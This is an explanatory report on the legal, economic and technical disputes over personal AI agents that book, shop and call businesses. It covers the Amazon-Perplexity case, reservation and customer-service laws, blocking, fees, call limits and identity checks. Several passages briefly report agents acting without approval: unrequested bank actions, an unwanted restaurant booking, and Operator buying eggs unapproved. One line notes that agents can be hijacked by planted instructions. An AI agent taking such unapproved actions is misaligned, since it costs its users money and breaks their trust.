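The law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the judges asked who had accessed Amazon's. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), they reasoned that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't access anything in the legal sense. It was the customers, using their own computers, who accessed Amazon's, not Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent, and they applied the principle that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

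In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the ruling. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. But the judges stressed that they were deciding only what "access" means on the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

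If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. The judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He worries that people could face serious legal trouble for failing to read the terms of every site they visit, but he also notes that Amazon had made it clear it didn't want these agents. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers grab concert tickets. A tool's maker can lose in court if it does enough to help its customers use the tool.

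On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to FindLaw (2026), and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what it had told the judges. This could matter a lot, because the ruling assumed that customers reached Amazon through their own computers. The case is back before the trial court, and there appears to be no final judgment yet.

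Amazon began blocking Muse that same weekend, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate terms "to which our customers have agreed". Muse would be a harder case than Comet because it runs on a virtual machine in Meta's data centres. Amazon could argue that Meta's computers, not the customer's, connect to its site. Meta could reply that a rented computer is still the customer's tool. The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle this question.

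*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents an economic model of the dispute. In the model, a platform that can ban agents at will discourages users and developers from investing in them, because it can shut the agents out or demand a share of the gains once the work is done. But if users can send any agent they like, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and to other people. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms should not be able to refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. To be certified, an agent would have to show the user's permission, keep records, limit its requests and stop when the user withdraws permission. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on a certifier being able to tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

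### New York's reservation law

New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act bars outside reservation services from listing, advertising, promoting or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. It was a response to the resellers who left Cote with empty tables, and was signed in December 2024 and took effect in February 2025. The penalty is up to $1,000 for each violation.

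In *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) asks whether that includes personal agents, and mentions an entrepreneur whom Resy banned in August because his agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib "hundreds of times every hour of the day".

The argument for applying the law to personal agents starts with its definition of a reservation service, which includes internet services that arrange tables for customers, as these agents do. If an agent's maker also advertises that subscribers can get into sought-after restaurants, the maker is arguably promoting reservations at those restaurants and charging for them through the subscription.

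The narrower reading seems more convincing for an ordinary booking. The agent makes a new reservation in the name of the person who will eat there, and nobody lists or sells an existing one. Legislators wanted to stop people from trading in tables, and a diner who asks a secretary to keep ringing a restaurant isn't doing that. But this reading doesn't address the restaurants' newer complaint, because an agent that checks for tables all day can shut out other diners without selling anything. The federal law against ticket bots wouldn't help the restaurants either, since it covers only event tickets.

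### A right to reach a human

Spain has gone furthest in giving customers a legal right to reach a person. Its customer service law, Law 10/2025, took effect in late December 2025, and companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water, transport, telecoms and banking. They may not rely on automated answering alone, and they must connect customers to a person on request. They must answer 95% of phone requests for a person within three minutes on average, and fines can reach €100,000.

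Personal agents could make that target expensive to meet. On the earlier phone line, suppose calls last four minutes on average. At 9 calls an hour, one employee answers only about 56% of callers within three minutes, while two answer just over 95%. If agents add 4.5 calls an hour, two employees answer only 88% in that time, and the company needs a third. The law gives the right to customers, and it isn't clear whether an agent that asks for a human on a customer's behalf can claim it too.

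The EU as a whole has a narrower right, which covers financial services sold at a distance. Since 19 June 2026, a directive has let consumers who are dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a human before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, and its 2025 consultation on the act raised the difficulty of reaching a person when a company uses a chatbot. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the proposal, so a general right is probably years away.

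Most American adults want such a right, according to the Johns Hopkins poll, but no federal law provides one for customer service in general. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI on customer service calls and to transfer callers to a human in the United States on request. It appears not to have passed, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless it passes before then. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans to let bank customers reach a human by pressing a single button, but it seems not to have issued a final rule.

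## What can companies and agent makers do to reduce the harm?

While courts and legislators work out who is responsible for what agents do, many companies have started blocking them. This is the quickest remedy, but it also stops people who use agents for ordinary errands. Companies and agent makers can also make requests cost something, limit how many an agent sends, require agents to prove whom they work for, or replace the phone call with something better.

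### Blocking

A company can forbid agents in its terms of service, detect and stop them with software, or both. Most large websites already use software to detect and stop scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. The software looks for signs such as an internet address in a data centre, clicks that come too fast for a person, or a failed picture puzzle. Using it against personal agents too costs a company little.

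Resy banned bots after large numbers of them took tables at its restaurants, so its ban protects other diners. United says it wants to protect the customer who sends the agent. On 11 November, United (2026) announced that it would keep unauthorised personal agents off its digital services and stop them from booking through travel agencies. It said that sharing a password with an agent can expose sensitive information, that agents may buy things or spend air miles by mistake, and that some automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person has to confirm that the bags contain no explosives.

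That rule is a good reason to have the passenger confirm one step, but it doesn't explain why an agent isn't allowed to book the seat. The password argument explains more of the ban, because an agent that logs in as the customer can do almost everything the customer can. Even a simple booking requires personal and payment details, as CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) points out. Delta also stops agents from booking tickets, according to the Verge report that Slashdot quotes, but the airline's reasons are less clear.

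Several American banks and brokers have blocked agents from customer accounts. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called outside agents "just too risky" for clients and for the bank, which is developing its own tools to manage the risk. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reports that some customers had given agents their login details, and that a payment an agent makes with those details doesn't count as unauthorised. So the customer could bear the loss.

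There is little public evidence of harm at the banks. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that some agents had attempted actions their users hadn't requested. But an unnamed person cited by Dunya News said Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, had seen no such case. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said it was "not many". Still, a bank has reason to act early, because a wrong transfer can cost a customer far more than a wrong restaurant booking.

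Williams-Sonoma, which sells cookware and furniture, changed its terms in October. Customers now need the company's written permission to let an agent use their accounts or buy anything for them, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026). The terms also make customers responsible for everything that happens on their accounts, "whether or not you authorized that activity". If an agent orders the wrong sofa, the company can cite both rules. It did not give KQED a reason for the change before the article appeared.

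Blocks also affect honest users. eBay locked Alex Wennerberg's account after Instinct, a new assistant he was trying out, added more than 20 listings. Gazetteer SF reports that eBay also suggested he change his passwords on other sites. eBay noticed the listings because they were added so quickly, but speed is a poor test of whether an agent has permission, since a thief who added one listing an hour might have escaped notice.

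Some companies block agents without meaning to. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that checks that a visitor is human have stopped agents even at Walmart, which has a partnership with Meta. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that sites can mistake agents for scrapers. If companies add more puzzles to these checks, people who browse for themselves will have to solve them too.

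Determined users can often get around a block. Muse is fairly easy to recognise because it runs in Meta's data centres, but an agent that operates the browser on its user's own computer looks much more like a person. Strict blocking may therefore mostly stop agents that are not disguised.

### Does a ban protect customers or the company?

Williams-Sonoma bans its customers' agents but has its own, an "AI Sous Chef" named Olive. Amazon blocks Muse while offering Buy for Me, which shops on other companies' websites. Amazon also sells adverts in its search results, and an agent looking for the cheapest kettle may ignore them.

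Airlines have a similar motive. Menon (2026) reports in *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* that JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry partly that AI intermediaries could eventually ask to be paid. Aviation Week carries a warning that agents could weaken airlines' influence over prices, extras and loyalty schemes, much as many hotels gave up power to online travel agencies. Wurster, too, said Schwab wanted to control "the experience" as well as how customers prove their identity.

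Safety concerns can be valid even when a company also has a commercial motive for banning agents. One way to judge a ban is to ask whether the company would admit a competitor's agent that met strict safety conditions, such as working without the customer's password and getting approval for each payment. If so, the ban is mainly about safety, but if the company would admit only its own agent or one whose maker pays, the ban is mainly about money. United's ban covers "unauthorized" agents, but the company didn't explain in its announcement how an agent could be authorised.

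A company that blocks an AI agent loses the sale only if the customer goes elsewhere or gives up. Most customers can still book the flight themselves, so Meta exaggerates when it replies to the blocks that a company that turns away an agent turns away the customer behind it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*).

### Disabled people who rely on an agent

Some customers can't easily book for themselves. Computer Weekly's *Online retail accessibility is failing disabled customers* (2026) reports that disabled shoppers regularly meet barriers online and have to work around them or give up. A blind person may use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud, but it can't describe a button that has no text label. *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* (Gullo, 2026) cites an annual automated scan of the million most popular home pages by WebAIM,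 an accessibility organisation. The 2026 scan detected accessibility failures on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% the year before.

An agent could help such a customer use a badly made page, but not yet reliably. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) summarises a diary study in which eight blind people used an agent in 12 applications over three weeks. With GPT-5, the agent carried out 52.5% of the commands the researchers evaluated. It sometimes misread parts of the screen, lost track of conditions the user had set, or failed to stop at the right point. In another experiment, 30 blind and partially sighted people completed tasks more successfully with a prototype they could talk to than with a screen reader.

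GPT-5 is now an old model, and 52.5% may still be an improvement for someone who couldn't use the page at all. But users who can't see the screen will find it harder to notice an agent's mistakes, so they especially need a confirmation step that works without sight.

Williams-Sonoma's terms cover any "AI-enabled software" that uses an account or buys something for a customer. Read literally, they could include an AI screen reader that fills in the order form. A disabled customer can ask for written permission, but other customers don't have to ask before buying. A company could make an exception for disabled people, but it would have to either ask for proof of disability, which is intrusive, or accept everyone's word, which Loosemore fears people would abuse. It could avoid that choice by admitting every agent that meets the same safety conditions.

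### Charging for access

According to Slashdot's extract, Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose makers pay for its data licensing programme. Neely calls this "a price list, not a principle". The fee covers Yelp's costs and makes agent companies pay for material they profit from. But an agent that finds a restaurant on Yelp may then phone it, and the restaurant gets none of the fee for answering the call. A large company like Meta can also afford such fees more easily than the volunteers behind a free agent.

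A charge works better when it matches the cost to the recipient. In the earlier repair-quote example, each call cost a firm $2 in staff time, and a user who also had to pay that $2 would have stopped after eight calls instead of twenty. But a repair firm has no simple way to collect $2 from an agent. It could use a premium-rate number, but customers who ring in person would have to pay too. The agent's provider could bill its user for each call, which would reduce the number of calls just as well, but the provider would keep the money.

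Restaurants can charge more easily, through deposits and cancellation fees. Suppose a user has an agent book a table for four at each of three restaurants for Friday evening, meaning to choose one on the day. If each restaurant charges $25 a head for cancelling less than 24 hours ahead, the two unwanted tables would cost $200. The user will therefore want to cancel them by Thursday evening, which gives the restaurants a day to find other guests. An agent could help by cancelling before the deadline, which a person might forget.

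But a free cancellation period lets the user hold all three tables for weeks, while other diners see a full restaurant and give up. To discourage that, a restaurant could take $5 for every booking and deduct it from the bill of guests who come. The two spare tables would then cost the user $10 even if the agent cancelled them early.

Guests who are ill also get charged, as do users whose agents booked a table they never wanted, like the man in Los Angeles with the $200 fee. Some guests will try to get the money back by sending a seven-paragraph complaint written by a chatbot. Some agents, such as Google's Call for Me, can't pay, so a restaurant that takes bookings by phone may have to send the user a payment link.

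### Limits on the agent

The simplest way for providers to reduce the number of calls is a daily cap, like Muse's reported 20 per subscriber. A cap stops one person from ringing every plumber in the state, but it doesn't protect a popular restaurant from many subscribers who each ring once. When an agent is collecting repair quotes, a lower limit on each errand, such as eight calls, would help more.

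A provider could protect businesses by limiting calls to each one, but it would then have to decide which users' calls not to make. For simple questions, it can avoid this by sharing answers between users. If 30 users want to know the waiting time at the same restaurant between six and eight in the evening, the provider can call every 15 minutes and pass on the latest answer, which takes eight calls. Google already limits repeated calls for the same information. Bookings are harder to combine because each needs its own table. Separate limits also don't cap the total, since six providers that each allow five calls a day could still make 30 calls to the same restaurant.

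A provider can also restrict its agent to calling businesses on a verified list. To join the list, a business would have to show that its number was its own, for example by reading back a code sent to it. The agent would then be much less likely to call a fake airline helpline, or to wake a private person because somebody mistyped a number. But the list would need constant updating, and a plumber who started work last month might be missing from it and lose jobs. Meta limits Muse to American businesses, but it is unclear how Meta checks that a number belongs to one.

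### Is it practical to opt out?

A business can stop Google's automated calls by saying "Please stop calling my business" when it answers one, or by changing the settings in its Google profile. The settings have separate switches for customers' bookings and enquiries and for the calls Google makes to update its own listings, so an owner can keep the bookings and refuse the other calls. Google may still have people call to check the firm's details. A firm that wants to stop the calls Google makes to map its phone menu has to leave a voicemail on a different number.

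A small firm would have to repeat the process with every provider. If there are ten providers and each opt-out takes 15 minutes to find and complete, the firm would spend two and a half hours, or $75 at $30 an hour. If each call costs the firm $2, opting out saves money only if it prevents at least 38 calls. A busy restaurant might reach that number within weeks, but a piano tuner might never do so. New providers will also appear, and an open-source agent such as OpenClaw has no central office that could remove a number from every user's list.

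The larger obstacle is that the person who answers often doesn't know whose agent is calling, and so can't look up the right settings page. Dave Strauss had this problem at Bouchon Racine. An opt-out during the call is much more practical for a small firm. Each agent would have to name its provider and recognise a plain request to stop, and the provider would have to apply that request to all its users. The firm could then opt out of calls from ten providers in ten short conversations.

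A business would need only one entry in a shared register. The United States already has a register for telemarketing, the National Do Not Call Registry, but it is meant for personal numbers. An agent register could hold more detailed requests, such as "no calls between six and ten" or "book on our website". The operator would have to verify who owns each number, or a restaurant could sign up its competitor. Like the telemarketing register, it would do little to stop callers who ignored it.

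### Proving which agent it is and whom it works for

Companies could replace many of these blunt rules if they could recognise a legitimate agent. Suppose Claire Martin's agent tries to book a table on a restaurant's website. The restaurant needs to know who runs the agent, whether Martin sent it, and what she has allowed it to do.

To show who runs the agent, the provider creates two linked codes, called keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. Each time the agent requests a page, the provider's software uses the secret key to add a signature covering the address of the restaurant's site and the time. The restaurant's software looks up the published key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, and can't save one for later because each soon expires. The method follows HTTP Message Signatures, an internet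 standard from 2024. The network company Cloudflare promotes it for bots under the name Web Bot Auth, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests this way in 2025.

To link the agent to Martin, the site can use OAuth, the method behind many "log in with Google" buttons. The agent sends Martin to the site's own login page, where the site asks him to approve a specific set of permissions. These might let the agent book and cancel tables but not see his saved cards. If Martin agrees, the agent receives a token, a limited pass that he can cancel at any time. The agent never learns his password, which would remove one of United's main objections.

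Payments need a further check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. Martin's device signs one that lists the goods and the price, and the shop and the card company can verify it before any money moves. If Martin won't be watching the purchase, the mandate can set limits in advance, such as two tickets for at most $150. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, uses signed web requests to let a shop check that Visa has approved the agent. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, can give a shop a payment token that works only there and only up to a set amount. It is unclear how many shops now run any of these checks.

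If Instacart had required a signed mandate, Operator could not have bought the eggs for Geoffrey Fowler, because he had not signed one. In the dispute over the $200 restaurant fee, a mandate would show whether the man had approved the booking and its terms.

| Check | Who runs the agent? | Who is the user? | Did the user approve the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | Yes | No | No |
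| OAuth token | Usually | Yes, to the site | Only the type of action |
| Payment mandate | Usually | Yes | Yes, or the limits set in advance |
| Signed caller ID | No | Only if the call uses the user's number | No |

None of these checks shows that the agent understood the errand. If someone hijacks it with a planted instruction, its requests still carry a valid signature. A mandate for "anything up to $500" still allows many mistakes, and users may approve purchases without reading them. Signing will also spread only if companies treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, because providers have little reason to sign requests if companies use the signatures only to block them. Williams-Sonoma's terms require automated tools to identify themselves but also forbid customers from using them without permission, so an honest agent gains nothing by identifying itself.

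Phone companies have a similar system, called STIR/SHAKEN, which large American ones have had to use since 2021. When the agent dials, its phone company signs a record of both numbers, the time and a grade. An A means the company knows its customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means it knows the customer but can't confirm that they may use the number, and a C means it has only passed on a call from elsewhere. The restaurant's phone company checks the signature and may show the host that the number is verified.

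Older parts of the phone network can drop the signature. Even when it arrives, it confirms only the number, so a fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way may get an A. An extension can add the caller's name and the reason for the call, so a screen could show "AI assistant for Claire Martin, table booking". The restaurant would need a phone that displays this, and somebody would have to check that it was true.

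A text message can achieve much of this today. The restaurant holds the booking provisionally, texts the details to the customer's mobile, and confirms it when the customer replies. A customer who sees "Thursday" instead of "Friday" can correct it, and an invented number produces no reply. The restaurant will lose a few guests who overlook the message. If the agent can read and answer its user's texts, a reply is weaker evidence that a person has checked the details.

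### Booking without a phone call

A booking interface built for agents lets them reserve a table without phoning the restaurant. The agent sends the date, time and party size, and the restaurant's software returns the free tables and any deposit and cancellation terms. If the user approves, the agent sends a name and contact details and gets a reference number. Neither side can mishear the details, and the agent doesn't have to rely on a host's word that the table is booked. If a restaurant gets 100 agent bookings a month and each takes three minutes by phone, moving 80 of them to an interface saves four of the five hours spent on those calls.

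Shops are moving in this direction faster than restaurants. Slashdot's extract reports that Muse can shop at partners such as Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and that Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, has opened its network of shops to agents. According to ClawBeat, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses. With a shared standard, a small shop would not have to build a separate connection for each agent. But Neely says Google enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout automatically. Some may have learned of it only when an order arrived, as with Amazon's Buy for Me.

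A good interface for agents could also affect people who don't use them. Flanagan (2026) explains in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that agents rely on some of the same hidden labels and descriptions as screen readers. A shop that labels its buttons properly for agents therefore helps blind customers too. If it builds a separate interface for agents instead, it may have less reason to fix its ordinary pages. Flanagan considers either result possible. Under its draft charter, a proposed working group on agents at the W3C, which sets web standards, would coordinate with two of the W3C's accessibility groups.

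An interface wouldn't add tables at a restaurant like 4 Charles Prime Rib, and it could make the race for them worse, since an agent could send its request the instant bookings opened. A lottery would remove the advantage of speed. The restaurant would collect requests for an hour and then draw the winners, so in the earlier example of 200 people and 40 tables, everyone would have a one-in-five chance with or without an agent. The lottery would also need one of the identity checks to make sure each person entered only once, because someone whose agent entered under ten names would have a nearly 90% chance of getting at least one table.

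A restaurant without booking software can't offer agents an interface unless it pays for the software and learns to use it. An AI receptionist would answer the agents' calls, but it also costs money and can make the same mistakes as any voice agent. The cheapest alternative is probably a number that accepts text messages. Agents would text their requests instead of calling, and the host would answer when the dining room was quiet. Texts are even cheaper to send than calls, so providers would still have to limit them. A provider could also collect the day's requests and send them as one list at three in the afternoon, and the host would answer yes or no beside each name.
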